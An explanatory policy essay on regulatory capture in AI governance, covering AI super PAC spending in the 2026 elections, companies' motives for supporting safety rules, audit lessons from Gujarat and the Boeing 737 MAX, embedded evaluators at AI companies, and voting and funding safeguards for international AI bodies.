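The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher,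 who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The side with more money therefore lost the seat, and the side that wanted light regulation got a winner who also supports safety rules. In all, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The most they spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

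Money can still buy influence without changing who wins. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the November elections, mostly on safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the cryptocurrency industry using the same tactic to reward friendly politicians and make its record look better. The industry's main network won all 74 races where it backed the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that these groups get much of their power from politicians' fear of them, and that the losses in 2026 have reduced that fear.

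The elections clearly meet one part of Carpenter and Moss's test, since donors set out to change policy. But Congress has not yet overridden state AI laws, so there is no new federal law to examine for a shift. If it does in 2027, researchers could check whether members who received the money later changed their positions, and whether similar members who received none did too. If Congress passes strict safety rules instead, researchers should ask the same questions about Public First's donors, because a donor can profit from a strict law that costs its rivals more.

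### When companies ask for regulation

Almost any safety rule with fixed costs, even a good one, favours large companies. The blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators. American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis were meant to make banks safer but also drove many small ones out of business. A large company that supports such a rule may want the safety, the advantage over its rivals, or both.

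Evidence about the company's conduct can help to separate these motives.

| What to examine | Would suggest self-interest | Would suggest public benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Rivals must, while equally dangerous models from the company or its partners escape | Every developer that creates the risk must, including the company |
| Cost to the company | The rule requires only what it already does | The rule requires expensive changes from it too |
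| Private lobbying | It asks officials for softer terms than it supports in public | It asks for the same terms |
| Response to a stricter draft | It withdraws its support without a good reason | It accepts the draft or gives reasons that outsiders can check |

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would apply to Anthropic itself but exempt developers below certain levels of revenue and research spending, so the proposal does not look like a simple attempt to shut out start-ups.

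But fixed costs would still burden a developer that has just crossed the threshold more than an established one. Anthropic also already does much of what its proposal would require. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies might want their existing practices written into law because their competitors would then have to spend more, while they would not. To judge the proposal, officials would need each developer's likely costs and a list of the companies that different thresholds would cover. They should also ask whether a lower threshold would cover additional dangerous models or only add paperwork.

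The same questions apply to the international forum that Altman proposed at Évian and the American-led standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested. If the founding companies wrote tests that only their own staff could run, newcomers would depend on them for approval. The forum could also weaken regulation if companies told governments to postpone national laws until it reached an agreement. It would be a good sign if its sponsors supported national laws in the meantime and let outsiders write the tests.

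Companies deny that they want rules in order to hurt smaller rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that the California law it had supported exempts smaller companies. Altman told senators in 2023 that new rules should not stop small companies and open-source developers from innovating.

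This answers the charge well for start-ups in general, but less completely for those that train competing models, which are rivals more than customers. A company's private requests are better evidence than its public statements, and Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In 2023, for example, when Altman was calling for regulation around the world, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had asked EU officials the year before not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it wanted a different kind of regulation.

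People who accuse others of regulatory capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations and cite statements by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders later funded Leading the Future. An investor in AI start-ups may describe a safety rule as capture because the rule would reduce its profits.

### Are international bodies easier to capture?

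Neither study of AI policy tested this, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture may look very different in international institutions. It is probably easier there, because international officials don't answer directly to voters, technical committees do much of the work, and few journalists attend the meetings. A government without AI specialists may also rely on a company's experts, or even put them in its delegation. InfluenceMap, a think tank, found in 2017 that business representatives sat in nearly a third of national delegations at an environmental meeting of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping.

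Banking offers a more direct example. The Basel Committee's second set of standards, from 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in 2009 that large international banks had captured the process, partly by getting involved before smaller banks and other groups knew what was at stake. AI developers could gain a similar advantage if an international body let them design their own safety tests.

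A company that wants a new worldwide rule, however, has to persuade many governments with different interests. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization voted to postpone a global charge on ships' emissions by a year, even though the main shipping association had supported the charge. The United States opposed it and threatened countries that voted for it.

Voting rules therefore affect which kind of capture is easier. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of winning over any one government, independently of the others, in a body with 30 members. If the body needs everyone's consent, the chance that at least one government will block a rule for the company is:

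1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

The company has almost no chance of winning over a majority to pass a rule against its rivals. Real governments influence each other, but the difference would still be large. A company can easily weaken a body that works by consensus, but would find it hard to turn that body against newcomers. Majority voting makes it harder for a company to block a rule through a single friendly government.

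For frontier AI, one government's support may matter more to a company than a majority of votes. An American developer that persuades the US government to reject a limit has little to fear from the other member countries, because they can't inspect its laboratories. Governments without frontier developers have less reason to protect those companies, but they also have fewer specialists who would notice if a technical committee chose a test that was too easy.

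## Safeguards against capture

Each safeguard closes only some of the channels through which companies influence officials. A ban on taking industry jobs, for instance, does nothing about a company that holds all the test data. *Managing Industry Influence in U.S. AI Policy* (2024), a brief from the research organisation RAND, recommends five remedies, which Longterm Wiki's *RAND research on AI regulatory capture* reproduces:

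- independently funded civil society groups
- ethics rules and other procedural safeguards
- technical staff for government and civil society
- disclosure of the industry's efforts to influence policy
- reporting duties that let officials verify what companies tell them

Wei and colleagues, who interviewed AI policy experts in 2024, wrote the brief and describe their discussion of remedies as preliminary. Most of the evidence on whether such remedies work comes from other industries.

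| Safeguard | Channel it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| In-house specialists on competitive pay | Dependence on companies' information | Salaries far above the usual public scale |
| Secure funding | Budget threats, and staff whom companies pay for | Legislators lose one way to correct a bad agency |
| Waiting periods between jobs | The prospect of a job in industry | Fewer experts apply |
| Published meetings and drafts | Private lobbying | Slower work, and a risk of exposing secrets |
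| Funded public advocates | Lobbying that nobody answers | Public money, and disputes over what the public wants |
| Review dates | Rules that outlive their purpose | A new chance to lobby at every review |
| Courts | Decisions without evidence or reasons | Delay, and an advantage for whoever can afford lawyers |
| Several regulators | Capture of a single agency | Duplicate work |

### Staff, money and job changes

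Officials who can run their own tests don't have to rely on a developer's claims. Fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion. Good pay also makes a later job in industry less tempting, but it may not prevent capture by itself. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found in 2003 that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

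One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that some government posts have no public funding and that companies can step in to pay for them. A levy on developers would avoid this, provided the companies can't bargain over it. The US Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug companies since 1992. It hired more reviewers with the money, but it also accepted deadlines for its decisions and renegotiates the terms with the industry every five years. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Legislators could set an AI levy by statute without committing the regulator to deadlines.

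Evidence is mixed on whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that the prospect of a private job generally seemed to make lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission tougher, perhaps because winning hard cases showed off their skill. A narrow rule therefore makes more sense than a general ban. An official could wait a year before joining a company whose models they had reviewed, and the agency could pay part of their salary in the meantime. Enforcing the rule could be difficult, since the interviewee who described the unfunded government posts also said that ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to review conflicts of interest rigorously.

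### Publicity, advocates, courts and rival regulators

If an agency publishes its successive drafts and records of its meetings, outsiders can compare what companies asked for with what changed. Most of the experts interviewed doubted that disclosure alone would do much to curb industry influence. One thought the most important stage might come before any draft exists, when officials decide what problem the law should address. To cover that stage, an agency would also have to publish companies' earliest written requests, with security details removed.

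Many US states pay an advocate to argue for households when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found in 2014 that regulators in those states allowed the companies lower returns. An AI advocate would have a harder job, because nearly everyone wants cheaper electricity but people disagree about how much risk to accept from AI. The advocate could still at least make sure officials heard another side. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67 percent of the New York Times' quotations came from commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society.

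Review dates suit a technology that changes quickly, but a law that expires unless legislators renew it lets opponents win by delaying. The US ban on assault weapons ended this way in 2004. It is safer to require a review and keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it.

Courts can check a captured agency only if someone other than the regulated company can sue. In 2007 Massachusetts and other states won a Supreme Court case against the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The ruling came more than seven years after campaigners first petitioned the agency, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

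Two regulators can expose each other's leniency if both examine the same company. Federal and state officials take turns examining some American banks, and Agarwal and colleagues (2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. The arrangement fails if companies can choose between the regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the office.

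### A seat for a public-interest group

Regulation often works better when officials and companies cooperate, but this closeness also makes capture easier. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) discusses a study of 96 Australian agencies. Agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and hired many of them from that industry. An agency for frontier AI would probably have all of these features.

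Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the problem with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz. If a company and its regulator cooperate, the company removes 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. If neither trusts the other, the company follows the letter of the law and removes only 75 tons for $3 million. If the company cheats while the regulator stays lenient, it removes 50 tons for $1 million. Normally the regulator can deter cheating by threatening to become strict again, but a captured regulator doesn't carry out the threat.

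Rotating the inspectors would make capture harder, but it would also destroy the long relationships that make cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give a public-interest group access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to sue as the regulator. If the regulator ignored cheating, the group could go to court itself. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the safety inspector, receive the report, and could pursue the case. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently reformed workplace safety along these lines.

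A company could capture the group too, perhaps by funding it or hiring its leaders. Another guardian appointed to watch the group could be captured in the same way. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose competition between groups. Many groups can see the information, and a rival can take the seat if the first group becomes too friendly with the company. Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), describes two ways to choose the group. Political parties could name their preferred groups at elections, or each citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group.

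They call their case "purely theoretical". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that it doesn't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. The objection is strong for AI, where few groups have the expertise to replace each other and some depend on money from people in the industry. A group that took money from one developer could also use its right to sue to target that developer's rivals.

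Secrecy is another difficulty, since no regulator should give a dozen organisations the details of how a model could help someone make a virus. The regulator could show those details only to a few people with security clearance and share the rest with everyone else, but then fewer rivals could tell whether the cleared group was doing its job.

A less ambitious version already exists in American banking. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, the government publishes data on banks' lending, and local groups use it to judge whether a bank serves their area. Scholars Strategy Network calls these "citizen audits". Published data on AI incidents could support similar audits without giving any group a formal role.

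### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution board. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

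But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them came under new rules, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

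- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

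The re-checks exposed widespread false reporting under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracted little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as legal.

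The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. Their incentives therefore seem to have mattered more than their honesty or skill.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and often stayed above it.

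Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70 percent of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with under 10 percent when pollution was below 1.5 times the limit. Better audits probably wouldn't have reduced pollution if the board had never punished anyone.

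*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports that air and water pollution fell by 28 percent. The economists' own paper supports that claim less strongly, especially for air. The average reduction it reports also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

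The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants received all the parts together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if the engineers who repeat the readings begin to collude with the auditors. Gujarat adopted a version of the system statewide in 2015, with software that assigns auditors at random and a fixed fee that the plants pay. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the new scheme cited it.

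### Boeing and the aviation model

People who want governments to regulate AI like aviation usually have in mind the requirement that a regulator approve every aircraft design before it carries passengers. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of this checking to the manufacturers' own employees. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees could act on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

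Boeing selected and paid these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 investigation by a US House of Representatives committee.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know this. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

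Delegation can work. American airlines had almost no passenger deaths between early 2009 and 2018, when the FAA was already delegating some of its work. But an AI regulator would lack the long record of crash investigations that helped the FAA decide which tasks to delegate. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for companies that interfere with their work. An AI agency that copied the aviation model would need these protections from the start, and enough engineers to repeat some of the checks itself.

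### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

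| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who limits its work | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant, through the price it will pay | The plant can hire a more lenient auditor next time |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | The researchers and the pollution board | Nobody; the board receives the report |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing and the FAA | Boeing staff controlled much of what the FAA learned |
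| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which grants the access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and the assessor, by agreement | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's new terms are clearly better than its earlier ones, which let Anthropic veto a review, and its staff can see much more than an auditor who visits for a day. But the AI companies granted this access voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government examiner. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. METR now works inside both companies, so it can compare their practices, but anything it overlooks may go unnoticed at both.

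Working inside a company can also change an evaluator's outlook. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. One employee told Beim they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Evaluators could reduce this risk by having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

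Evaluators can also have financial conflicts of interest. METR has traditionally relied on donations and declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Goodfire, a business that is one of OpenAI's assessors, received investment in 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Each evaluator should at least publish its investors and its income from AI companies.

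From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. If developers choose and pay the auditors, the audits will have the same conflict of interest as those under Gujarat's old system. Illinois could avoid this by assigning auditors from a qualified list and paying them from a fund that developers contribute to. The state could also receive the full report and decide whether proposed redactions protect secrets or only prevent embarrassment.

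Two parts of the Gujarat system would be difficult to copy. Dozens of audit firms took part there, but only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so each developer would soon get the same evaluators again. Evaluators also need months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries, and three years might be reasonable for AI evaluators.

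An audit's accuracy is also hard to judge. An engineer can measure a plant's waste water again a week later, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A bonus for matching the second team would then reward auditors for guessing its conclusion. Illinois could limit re-checks to questions with clear answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported and whether the results match its records.

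### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a market for regulation. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors. It would then license private regulators and require each AI developer to hire one. The private regulators would write detailed rules, check compliance and compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to achieve the required results.

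A private regulator could have more expertise than a ministry because it could pay technical staff more, and it could change its methods quickly. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* supports part of the case for private regulators, that governments alone are unlikely to manage AI's risks in time. But developers would choose their regulator, as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and a lenient regulator could attract more customers. Hadfield and Clark expect government oversight to prevent this.

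Such oversight is most likely to work for frequent harms. If chatbots give wrong medical advice thousands of times a year, officials can soon see which regulator's clients do worse. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose a lenient regulator lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The chance that ten years pass without a disaster is still about 90 percent (0.99¹⁰), so the regulator would probably keep its good record. The government would have to examine the regulator's methods directly, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

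Assigning developers to regulators at random would remove the regulators' incentive to be lenient, but also most of the competition among them. The government could restore some of that competition by assigning more developers to the regulators that do best when officials re-check their work.

### Safeguards for a coalition or international body

A company can influence a coalition through its own government, so the voting rules should stop any single state from blocking a safety standard. The United States can block the International Monetary Fund's most important decisions alone, because they require 85 percent of the votes and it holds about 16.5 percent.

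The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol has a better rule. Rich and poor countries have seven seats each on its committee. If they can't agree, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group.

An AI coalition could treat host states and other members as the two groups. If three of its 12 members were host states, a new standard would need eight votes, including at least two hosts and five others. To block it, a company would have to win over two host governments or any five members. The rule would also stop the nine other members from imposing a standard that every host opposes and would probably ignore, but it would not force a host state that lost the vote to enforce the standard.

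A seat on an international AI body is of little use to a state without AI companies if its officials can't follow the technical discussion. Since 2003, the UN's food and health agencies have run a fund that helps poorer countries take part in writing international food standards. An AI body could set up a similar fund to pay for advisers, and let each government choose its own so that the advisers don't all come from the leading AI countries.

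The body should also choose its own evaluators and rotate them between countries. States under nuclear inspection can refuse particular inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. An AI coalition could draw each team at random from a multinational pool and let a state refuse only one or two names. Staggered three-year terms, with a third of the team leaving each year, would keep some knowledge of the developer on the team while making long friendships with its staff less likely.

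A powerful state can also threaten the people who run an international body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove its director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have complicated American plans for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani did not return to the post.

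An AI body could give its head a single fixed term and let members vote on removal only after an independent panel has found misconduct. It could also cap any one state's share of the budget at, say, 15 percent and keep a year's spending in reserve. These measures would protect the staff, but the United States could still withdraw, leaving most frontier developers outside the body's jurisdiction.

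### Independence, expertise and democratic control

These safeguards conflict because a regulator needs independence, expertise and democratic control, and more of one often means less of another. Hiring from AI companies brings in expertise, but also people who share the companies' outlook and have friends there. Secure funding and fixed terms protect officials from politicians who take the industry's money, but also make it harder to correct officials who are wrong. Closer control by elected politicians lets voters correct those mistakes, but also gives donors another way to influence the agency.

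Dividing the work can ease the conflict. Elected legislators are best placed to decide how much risk the public should accept, because that is a question of values. Specialists can test whether a model exceeds that level, and a separate office can assign and pay the outside evaluators. Legislators should be able to remove an official for misconduct or neglect, but not for an unwelcome finding about a particular model. If they think the agency is too strict or too lenient, they can change the law in public.
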